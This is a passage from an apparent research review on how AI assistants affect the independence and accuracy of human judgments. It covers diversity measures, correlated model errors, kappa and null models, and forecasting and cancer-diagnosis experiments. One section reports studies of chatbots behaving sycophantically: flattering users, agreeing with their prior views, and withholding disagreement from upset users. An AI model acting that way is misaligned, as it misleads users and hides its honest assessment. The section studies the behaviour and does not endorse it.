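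The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), states that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. The paper reports that search was at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than search. In the release, first author Dustin Wright also says people see the same information over and over. He infers this from the models' output, since the study had no users. Few people would read 40 web pages on a topic or ask about it in 200 ways.

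The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score isn't always better. It also doesn't show what users would conclude. A model could mention many different facts about nuclear weapons and still lead every reader to the same conclusion about them.

### When the model sides with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It makes users less likely to converge on the same conclusion, because the model encourages each of them in the opinion they started with. But an answer that repeats a user's opinion gives her no new evidence for it.

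Suppose the crowd from the last section with a shared bias of 8 uses a sycophantic AI, which gives each user a figure halfway between its own estimate and the user's. Each user still moves 30% of the way toward the figure she sees, but that is only 15% of the way toward the AI's own estimate.

| | No AI | Neutral AI | Sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of conclusions | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
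| Individual squared error | 164 | 83.6 | 119.3 |
| Squared error of a large crowd's mean | 64 | 34.6 | 47 |
| Error correlation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Sycophantic advice preserves more disagreement than neutral advice, but it makes both individuals and the crowd less accurate, and users' errors are as correlated as if they had never asked the AI. If the AI exaggerated everyone's leanings equally in both directions, opinions would spread out more and the error correlation would fall, but only because individual errors would grow. Sycophancy does make a large crowd more accurate if its members have no shared bias. The squared error of the crowd's mean would be about 0.9 instead of 3.3, because each user takes in less of the AI's error.

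Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that the information in AI advice outweighed the sycophancy. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included forecasting the stock market and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

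A chatbot that the researchers instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, and the result was not significantly different from having no chat. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap. But the experiment measured the gap between two groups, which doesn't show how correlated people's errors were.

Chatbots may be more sycophantic when they have information about their users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 US college students and gave several models either the conversations or a profile summarising them. With a profile, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. Explanations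 of political topics moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found that stored memories made models' responses to related questions more similar and pushed the models toward sycophantic language.

A model can side with a user by withholding its disagreement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent evaluations of opinions posted on Reddit with their replies to users. When a model disagreed with an opinion in its independent evaluation, signs of the user's emotions, especially negative emotions, mainly made it more likely to take no position in its reply. That user isn't corrected and may never learn that the model's independent evaluation was negative.

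### Does switching provider restore independence?

The evidence suggests that rival models differ only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a set of job applications. On one leaderboard, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

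Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but by only two to seven percentage points. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Better models may agree more because they no longer make easy mistakes, so their remaining errors occur on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so fewer can overlap.

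The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not an error correlation. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as models.

More recent evidence suggests that the overlap persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A user might not know beforehand which model is best, so the vote could still be better than choosing one at random.

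Begin and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.40 between models from different families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, so using different models helps but still leaves the forecasts far from independent. Spiro found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three rival models on Metaculus questions.

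Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some agreement between the rankings is reasonable, because a badly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere.

People who give a model's answer only some weight will share less error than the models do. In the earlier example with 1,000 users and no shared bias, identical advice raised the crowd's squared error from 0.1 to 3.3. If the errors in the advice had a correlation of 0.68 between users, the crowd's squared error would be about 2.3, and with a correlation of 0.40 it would be about 1.3. These figures are rough because both correlations come from small models answering two-choice questions. Still, even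 if every user consulted a different model, their average would be far less accurate than if none of them had asked.

### How many people ask the same model?

Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and that several competitors claimed hundreds of millions each. One person may use several services, so these counts are not market shares. Users of the same service may also get different models.

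Suppose one provider had half of all users and three others had a sixth each. Two users chosen at random would have the same provider a third of the time. If everyone adopted the answer they received, the average correlation between users' errors would be 0.49, based on Begin and colleagues' correlations. Even a very large crowd would be worth about two independent people. It would be worth about 1.5 if everyone used the same provider, and about 2.5 if no two people did. With correlations this high between rivals, spreading users across more providers would restore little independence unless the providers' models also became less alike.

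## How is convergence measured?

The error correlations in the last section describe models. To measure whether people converge, researchers must compare people's own conclusions. Different measures can give opposite impressions of the same population. Some use only the conclusions, while others also require the true answers or a comparison group that worked without the AI.

### One question, three groups

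Suppose the true answer to a question is 50, and three groups of four people answer it.

| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 55, 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 52, 57, 67, 72 | 62 | 7.9 | 12 |
| 49, 50, 50, 51 | 50 | 0.7 | 0 |

The middle row is the top row with every value shifted by 12, so the two have the same standard deviation. The bottom row has almost no dispersion and no crowd error. Someone who saw only the standard deviations would wrongly worry about the bottom group and see no difference between the other two.

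Dispersion doesn't show whether people erred independently, either. The four people in the bottom row may be experts who worked alone, or they may all have read the same correct source. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about sets of AI models. A set that always agrees is ideal or as bad as possible, depending on whether the shared label is right. Diversity for its own sake may only add wrong answers.

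### Dispersion of numbers, categories and texts

Researchers usually measure the spread of numerical answers with the standard deviation. They can calculate it from a single question without knowing the correct answer, but a few extreme guesses can dominate it, which is why Lorenz and colleagues used the logarithms of the answers.

For answers that fall into categories, researchers can use *entropy*, which is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the categories, where p is the share of people who choose each one. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular answers that would have the same entropy. Suppose 100 people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four options before they consult an AI, and 85, 5, 5 and 5 afterwards. The equivalent number of answers falls from 3.6 to 1.8, whether the option that gained is right or wrong. Entropy also ignores how far apart the categories are,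 so a split between "5%" and "6%" counts as much as one between "5%" and "50%".

For written conclusions, researchers can convert each text into an embedding and measure the average distance between pairs. Embeddings reflect topic and style as well as conclusions, so two essays on whether to build a bridge may be close together even though one is for it and the other against. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness with metaphors, where responses with different ideas often received high similarity scores. To measure convergence on conclusions, it is safer to have readers sort the texts by conclusion and then calculate the entropy of the groups.

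### Shared shift

Researchers detect a shared shift by comparing the average answer of people who used the AI with that of similar people who answered the same question without it. If the top row in the table above were the answers without AI and the middle row the answers with it, the shift would be 12. Researchers can measure a shift without knowing the true answer, but they need it to tell whether the shift did harm.

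Without a comparison group, changes over time can mislead. Spiro compared human forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that they tended to move toward the models' answers (correlation 0.20). But both people and models may move toward the truth as evidence accumulates, so Spiro estimated the two movements together. The forecasts had moved about 6% of the way toward the eventual outcome and about 2% of the way toward the models' answers, with a margin of error on the second figure from −3% to +7%. He calculated that detecting an effect that small would take about 500 questions.

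Spiro also looked for a fall in variance and found none. But he had only the combined forecast for each question, so this test couldn't show whether individual forecasters had moved closer to one another.

### Error correlation

Error correlation is the measure closest to the definition of independence. It requires two or more people to answer the same questions, with known correct answers.

Measuring convergence takes a lot of data because even a correlation too small to detect easily can matter in a large crowd. In the example of 1,000 users who gave an AI's answer a weight of 0.3, the correlation was only 0.06, yet the crowd was equivalent to just 16 independent people. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.06 from zero would take about 1,100 questions with a single pair of users, but far fewer when averaging over all the pairs in a large group.

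Calculating a correlation removes each person's average error. Raising everyone's guesses by 12 on every question would not change the correlation between their errors, but it would raise the crowd's average by 12. The three models in Spiro's study all overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Their error correlation of 0.77 does not include that shared tendency.

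Forecast errors can also be correlated because some of the error comes from events that nobody could have predicted. If two people who have never met each give a 50% chance of heads for a series of coin tosses, their forecasts are perfect. Yet both are 50 percentage points too low whenever the coin lands heads and 50 too high whenever it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 1. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't reduce the error, as the correlation implies, but the correlation isn't evidence that their reasoning shares a flaw. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, taken from earlier research on crowds. A fairer comparison would use individual people who forecast the same 568 questions.

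### Why raw agreement misleads

On yes-or-no questions, accurate people will often agree even if they work independently, so how often they give the same answer doesn't by itself show convergence. If two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. At 90% accuracy they agree on 82%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, puts agreement at 90.5% for 95% accuracy and concludes that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy. An AI that raised everybody's accuracy from 80% to 90% and left their errors independent would therefore seem to have made them converge.

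The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure they call *error consistency*, which is an application of an older statistic, Cohen's kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two people "agree" on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and they judge independently, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 0 means they agree this often, and a κ of 1 means they are always right or wrong together. For example, two people who are each 80% accurate would be expected to agree on 68% of questions if they judged independently. If they actually agree on 84%, their κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

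When two people are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their errors, so it can go into the formula for the effective number of judgments. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) also interprets κ as the probability that one judge copies another's response, if the judge otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. Users of one AI copy the AI and not each other, so κ between them is lower than the rate at which they copy. If the AI and its users are equally accurate and each user adopts its answer at a follow rate r, κ between two users is r², so a κ of 0.25 means that each follows the AI half the time.

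Klein and colleagues also describe several ways in which κ can go wrong:

- Unequal accuracy puts a ceiling on it. If one person is right 90% of the time and another 60%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the better judge errs only where the other does.
- If exactly one of the two people is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. If both are, it is undefined.
- It is noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

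Error consistency has another weakness when questions have more than two options. It counts two people who choose different wrong answers as agreeing, because both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure that counts only matching answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues calculate the agreement expected by chance by assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Kim and colleagues instead looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and made a similar assumption about chance.

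### Kappa without an answer key

Researchers can also calculate kappa from the answers themselves, without knowing which are right. The expected agreement then depends on how common each answer is in the population, so kappa can hide convergence.

*Consistent but Biased* (2026) had groups of AI agents decide what to do in 20 clinical cases, with each group going through the cases three times. With a neutral chair, all three runs reached the same ruling in 50% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. With a chair instructed to be avoidant, they did so in 90% of cases, compared with 86% expected by chance. Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.31 for both. The expected figure of 86% implies that the avoidant group gave one ruling about 95% of the time, and the agreement this habit produces is counted as chance when kappa is calculated. If an AI persuaded nearly all its users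 to answer "yes" to everything, agreement would rise, but so would the agreement expected by chance, and kappa might not change.

Correcting a measure of agreement for chance requires choosing a definition of chance. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a critique of kappa and related statistics, quotes a 1981 complaint that many authors recommended kappa because it corrects for chance, although chance "has not been explicitly defined".

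### Shared difficulty looks like influence

People who have never influenced one another often err on the same questions because some questions are hard. In one of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people saw 160 silhouettes of objects for a fifth of a second each and matched each silhouette to one of 16 categories. They chose correctly about 75% of the time, and their errors overlapped much more than independent errors would have at the same accuracies, presumably because some silhouettes were hard for everybody.

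This kind of overlap can be numerically identical to the effect of a shared AI. Consider two populations, each with 80% accuracy:

- The *unaided* population answers independently. Half the questions are easy, and everybody gets them right. The other half are hard, and each person has a 60% chance of getting them right.
- In the *AI-using* population, each person has an 80% chance of being right on any question without help. On every question, each person adopts the AI's answer with a probability of one half. The AI is also right 80% of the time.

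| | Unaided, questions differ in difficulty | AI-using, questions equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two people | 76% | 76% |
| κ, or error correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of judgments, 101 people | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy of a majority of 3 | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Independence benchmark for 3 and for 101 | 89.6% and nearly 100% | 89.6% and nearly 100% |

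No measure that compares people in pairs can distinguish the AI-using population from the unaided one, but a majority vote among a large group can. On the hard questions, most unaided people are still right, so their majority vote is correct. When the AI is wrong, only 40% of its users are right, so their majority vote repeats its mistake. In groups of three, though, the AI users' majority vote is correct slightly more often.

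### Excess agreement compared with what?

To attribute agreement to a shared influence, a researcher has to assume how much agreement there would have been without it, an assumption called the null model. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim of excess agreement depends on the null model and on which judges and questions the researcher includes. Their data come from language models, but the argument applies to people too. The paper re-examines the results of the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote.

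Jo and colleagues used 72 models' answers to the Helm questions that Kim and colleagues had analysed, and 451 models' answers to 11,994 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They compared the null models that Kim and Goel had used with one that also allows questions to differ in difficulty. It comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for analysing tests. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

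Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates able models from less able ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. After estimating these quantities, Jo and colleagues subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated what was left between models. Any remaining correlation is agreement that ability and difficulty don't explain.

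Adding difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation on both leaderboards. For some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

A theorem in the paper shows that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers among any number of judges, there is a null model that treats the judges as independent and fits the pattern perfectly. The proof uses a hidden question type for every possible combination of right and wrong answers. On one type, for example, judges A and B are certain to be right and C is certain to be wrong. Once the type is known, every judge's result is fixed, so no correlation remains. A second theorem shows that if a series of increasingly flexible null models comes to fit the data arbitrarily closely, the unexplained covariance between any two judges shrinks to zero. On both leaderboards, the remaining correlations fell toward zero as Jo and colleagues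 increased the number of hidden dimensions from 1 to 64.

In the AI-using population above, for example, 90% of users are right on the 80% of questions that the AI gets right, and only 40% are right on the rest. A researcher who saw only these results could describe them perfectly as independent judgments on easy and hard questions, although the "hard" questions are just the ones the AI got wrong.

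### Who is in the sample?

The researcher could correct that mistake by asking people who hadn't used the AI. They would find the two sets of questions equally hard.

Jo and colleagues found the same problem when they changed which models they analysed. They trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were *random forests*, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. Among the random forests alone, the excess correlation almost disappeared, because "difficult" now meant difficult for random forests. It reappeared as they added other kinds of model. OpenAI's models on Helm also seemed uncorrelated until the sample included models from other companies. Convergence is therefore hardest to measure in a population that has already converged, and a study in which every participant used the same AI would have this weakness.

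The results don't settle how much the leaderboard models have in common. For Helm, Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models err independently after accounting for difficulty, or whether they are too similar for the test to work. For Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models that corresponded to who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at, and they conclude that some of the excess correlation there is real.

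One proposal for written answers is to test whether their embeddings are independent after allowing for factors such as topic and style, but its proponents say it is not yet clear how to build a null model that does this.

Some null models are still more reasonable than others under the theorem. A null model with a separate type of question for every combination of answers can describe any data, so it explains nothing. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model from theory, deciding beforehand which kinds of agreement it may explain, and checking whether other reasonable choices give the same result. In *Independent opinions?*, the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) reach a compatible view from voting theory. They distinguish four notions of independent opinion, and which one applies depends on how people interact and what evidence they share.

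The natural baseline for measuring an AI's effect on its users is similar people who answer the same questions without it. Both groups face the same difficulties and have much the same education, so neither factor explains a difference between them. The choice of null model affects the explanation for why errors coincide, but not how often the majority is wrong.

### Measuring the crowd's loss

The effective number of judgments is easy to understand, but in large crowds it is very sensitive to small changes in correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.01 to 0.02 halves its maximum from 100 to 50, and few studies could tell those correlations apart. It also describes the variance of an average, so it can't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Both populations in the table above have an effective number of 3.9, but their majorities are right 99% and 80% of the time.

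Crowd error measures the damage directly and needs no null model, but on a single question it depends heavily on luck. The answers 40, 45, 55 and 60 average 50, but four equally good judges could easily have averaged 45. A researcher therefore needs many questions with known answers, and a group without the AI to show what the error would otherwise have been. Crowd error also can't show whether a change came from individual accuracy or from correlation.

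Comparing a majority vote's actual accuracy with the accuracy expected if people's errors were independent is meant to isolate the effect of dependence between those errors. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. He, Li and colleagues (2025) call the gap between actual and expected accuracy a "dependence penalty" in their cancer-diagnosis study, *Tool and tutor?* (also titled *Tool and Trainer?*).

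The benchmark assumes that a person is equally likely to be right on every question. If some questions are harder for everyone, a gap appears even when people haven't influenced each other. In one of the cancer-diagnosis experiments, the gap was 5.1 percentage points among people who never had AI help. Only the difference between the gap among AI users and the gap in a group like this can be attributed to the AI.

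The gap also depends on the size of the committee. In the table above, the gap for three people is larger without AI (7.2 points, against 4.8 with AI), but for 101 people it is much larger with AI (about 20 points, against 1 without). A study of small committees could therefore rank two ways of using AI in the wrong order for a large vote.

He and colleagues also use a simpler index. For each of a person's errors, they count how many others in the same group made it too, then average the counts. This average falls when people become more accurate, because fewer people make any given error. A fall therefore doesn't by itself show that errors have become more independent.

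### When nobody knows the answer

Questions in ethics and philosophy usually have no known correct answers, and people disagree about whether some of them have correct answers at all. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Without known answers, researchers can't calculate error correlation, crowd error or the gap to the independence benchmark, but they can still measure dispersion, shared shift and agreement between answers.

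When two people answer the same numerical question, the difference between their answers equals the difference between their errors, because the correct answer cancels out. Researchers can therefore measure how far apart two people's errors are without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a researcher randomly gives each person one of two AIs. If pairs given the same AI answer more alike than pairs given different ones, the AIs must be responsible, since the questions and the kinds of people are the same.

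In the earlier example with 1,000 users and a weight of 0.3, two users of the same AI would have an average squared difference of 98. If the rival AI were equally accurate and its errors were independent, two users of different AIs would have an average squared difference of 104.5. Half the gap is about 3.2, which is the shared AI error that remained in the crowd's average. The researcher can calculate this without knowing the correct answers. But the method misses errors that both AIs make, because they cancel out along with the truth. If the two AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.4, the method would find only 60% of the shared error.

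On a moral question, the same comparison shows how much people's views depend on which AI they consulted. If the question has a correct answer, and most users of one AI conclude that an act is permissible while most users of the other conclude that it isn't, at least one majority is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. If both groups move the same way, the AIs may have given everyone a good argument or the same bad one, and measuring agreement can't distinguish these cases.

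### The measures compared

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Numerical answers moving closer together | A shared shift; whether the answers are right | One question; no answer key |
| Entropy | Answers concentrating in fewer categories | Whether the popular answer is right; distance between categories | One question with many respondents; no answer key |
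| Distance between embeddings | Texts becoming more alike | Opposite conclusions in similar language | Texts on one topic, and a baseline for that topic; no answer key |
| Shared shift | Everyone moving in the same direction | Whether the move did harm, unless the truth is known | A comparison group without the AI |
| Error correlation | Errors that rise and fall together | A constant shared bias; the cause of the overlap | Many questions with known answers, each answered by several people |
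| Raw agreement | How often people give the same answer | Whether they agree because they are accurate | Shared questions; no answer key |
| Error consistency (κ) | More overlap in errors than accuracy implies | Shared difficulty as a separate cause; different wrong answers | Several hundred shared questions with known answers, and similar accuracy |
| Kappa on answers | More matching answers than their popularity implies | A general move toward one answer | Shared questions with varied answers; no answer key |
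| Effective number of judgments | Loss of precision in an average | Shared bias; the accuracy of a vote | A precise estimate of error correlation |
| Crowd error | Harm to the combined answer | Why the error changed | Many questions with known answers, and a comparison group |
| Gap to the independence benchmark | Majority accuracy lost because errors coincide | Whether difficulty or influence caused it; results for other group sizes | Individual answers to many questions with known answers, and a comparison group |

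## What has happened to crowd accuracy where the answers are known?

In three experiments, AI help made individuals more accurate, but its effect on groups varied. Groups became less accurate at classifying images and more accurate at diagnosing cancer. In the third experiment, on forecasting, one assistant either improved or harmed the group's accuracy, depending on whether the analysis included a question about Bitcoin. A fourth study detected no AI influence on a public forecasting site soon after ChatGPT's release.

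### Classifying images

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied people who classified images with advice from an AI. The advice made individuals more accurate and their answers more alike. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate groups, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

Fügener and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss of "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that the AI doesn't. In an image task, this means the images a person would label correctly and the AI would label wrongly. A person who follows the AI more often does better on the images it gets right and worse on the ones it gets wrong. If the AI is more accurate than she is, her overall accuracy rises. But a group can improve on the AI only where the AI is wrong, so it most needs the knowledge she gives up.

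To see how large the loss can be, suppose the AI correctly labels 80 of 100 images, each of which has two possible labels. Without help, each person is right 65% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's and to everyone else's.

| How often each person follows the AI | Individual accuracy | Individual accuracy where the AI is wrong | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
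| Never | 65% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 20% of the time | 68% | 52% | nearly 100% |
| 30% of the time | 69.5% | 45.5% | 80% |
| 50% of the time | 72.5% | 32.5% | 80% |

The majority's accuracy drops abruptly once people follow the AI more than about 23% of the time. Beyond that point, fewer than half are right on the images the AI gets wrong, so the majority repeats all of the AI's mistakes. Between the second and third rows, each person's accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, while the majority's falls by 20. An average of numerical estimates has no such threshold, because the AI's error shifts the average gradually as people give the advice more weight.

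The groups in the study were simulated. In a real group that talked before voting, someone who had spotted the AI's mistake might have persuaded the others. The study also predates ChatGPT, and people who can question an AI about its answer may follow it more or less often than people who can't.

The researchers avoided this harm when they personalised the AI's advice, and both individuals and simulated groups did well. This may be because a mistake reaches fewer people when they don't all receive the same advice. In the example above, the majority would stay accurate as long as fewer than 23% of people followed the AI on any one image.

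### Forecasting six quantities

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested chatbots on questions that nobody could yet answer. On 21 November 2023, they asked people recruited online to forecast six figures for the end of December, and offered prizes for accuracy. The analysis covers 991 people, whom the researchers had assigned at random to one of three assistants:

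- The *good assistant* was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", one of the exceptionally accurate people found in forecasting tournaments.
- The *biased assistant* was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before.
- The *control assistant* was an older and weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to make forecasts.

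Participants had to send their assistant at least one message but could use it as much as they liked. The researchers measured each forecast's distance from the true figure and limited the influence of extreme values. They then divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, so that they could average errors measured in dollars with errors measured in numbers of flights.

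The average individual error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the biased one, so the two stronger assistants reduced it by 24% and 28%. The difference between those two was not statistically significant. The researchers also got a forecast from each of these assistants, so it can be compared with the forecasts of the people who used it.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Its users' average error | Biased assistant's own forecast | Its users' average error | Control group's average error |
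|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 0.66 | 13% too high | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 0.34 | 471% too high | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 2.10 | 57% too high | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 0.15 | 46% too high | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| AI papers published in a month | 55% too low | 0.30 | 322% too high | 0.47 | 0.68 |
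| Rubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 0.54 | 70% too high | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The biased assistant's own forecast was worse on all six questions, but its users were more accurate than the good assistant's users on three of them. On the question about flights, the biased assistant's users had almost no error even though its forecast was 46% too high. Many must have rejected its figure or received a different one in conversation. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may help people forecast, whatever figure it gives them.

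To measure the groups' accuracy, the researchers used the median forecast on each question.

| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Error of the median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average individual error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

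The group with the biased assistant was the most accurate across all six questions. Without the Bitcoin question, it was the least accurate, with almost twice the control group's error, even though its members were individually 29% more accurate than the control group's. The group with the good assistant did slightly better than the control group in both analyses, but the margins of error were too wide to show a clear difference.

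The Bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, in trillions of calculations per second. Many people guessed far too low, and some may have given the price of a bitcoin in dollars instead. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher among users of the biased assistant. An assistant that overestimates is useful when most people's guesses are much too low. On the other five questions, the control group's median was already close to the truth, so such an assistant was more likely to worsen it than improve it. In the earlier model of shared advice, too, an inaccurate AI can help a crowd if its errors run in the opposite direction to the crowd's.

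Six questions can't settle whether AI advice makes crowds more or less accurate. Judging from the averages, the error of the median on the Bitcoin question was about 2.6 in the control group and 1.1 with the biased assistant, so this question accounts for more than three quarters of the control group's total error. Across all six questions, the biased assistant reduced the error of the median by an average of 0.14. If we treat the six as a sample of the questions people might ask, that difference has a standard error of at least 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance.

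The researchers' own margins of error are much narrower, such as 0.51 to 0.53 for the good assistant's 0.52. A range that narrow can describe how the result might vary with other participants, but not with other questions. Recruiting more people would have narrowed it further without showing whether the assistant tends to mislead a crowd, because everyone who uses the assistant is exposed to the same tendencies on each question.

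It is also somewhat unclear what the median measured. The researchers write that they looked at median forecasts, but also that they calculated medians of the "dependent variable", which was each person's error. The two can differ a lot. If four people guess 40, 45, 55 and 60 and the truth is 50, the median forecast has no error, but the median of their errors is 7.5. If the published figures are medians of errors, they describe a typical member of each group, not the group's combined forecast.

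Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot. The control group's chatbot didn't forecast, so its users may have resembled people without AI, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot to compare them with.

### Diagnosing cancer

The cancer-diagnosis experiments by He and colleagues give the strongest evidence that AI help can make a group more accurate. The participants were 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China who were new to reading scans. After a lecture and a workshop on ten real cases, they each classified 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the true diagnoses.

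The AI was an image-analysis system, not a chatbot. It outlined the suspicious spot on a scan, listed measurements such as its volume, and estimated the probability of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The trainees knew it could be wrong, and they could always see the scan themselves.

The first experiment divided 336 trainees into groups that had the AI only during the workshop, only while diagnosing the 30 scans, at both stages, or never. The second experiment tested what 240 trainees retained. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. Another saw a simplified version in the workshop, with the outline and the probability but no measurements, and a third never had AI help. The second experiment's results come only from the last 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed without AI.

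The researchers formed every possible committee of three within each group and took each committee's majority vote. The last column of the table below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the possible gain from voting the committees achieved. It would be 0% if the members always made the same mistakes and 100%, matching the benchmark, if they erred independently.

| When trainees had the AI | One trainee | Majority of three | Independence benchmark | Share of possible gain |
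|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, 30 scans** | | | | |
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 35% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 26% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 76% |
| Workshop and diagnosis | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 79% |
| **Second experiment, last 15 scans, all unaided** | | | | |
| Never | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 45% |
| First 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 68% |
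| Workshop only, simplified version | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 39% |

Trainees who used the AI while diagnosing formed more accurate committees than unaided trainees, and voting improved their accuracy more, even though a shared adviser should make errors coincide. The likely reason is that the unaided trainees already shared many errors, and the AI made one common mistake rarer, leaving errors that were more varied. Unaided committees classified 41.5% of the benign scans as malignant, compared with 13.2% for committees whose members used the AI while diagnosing.

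Despite this improvement, committees of trainees who had the AI only during diagnosis missed more cancers than unaided committees did (21.6% compared with 17.5%). Only the group that had the AI at both stages reduced both kinds of error, missing 9.1% of the cancers.

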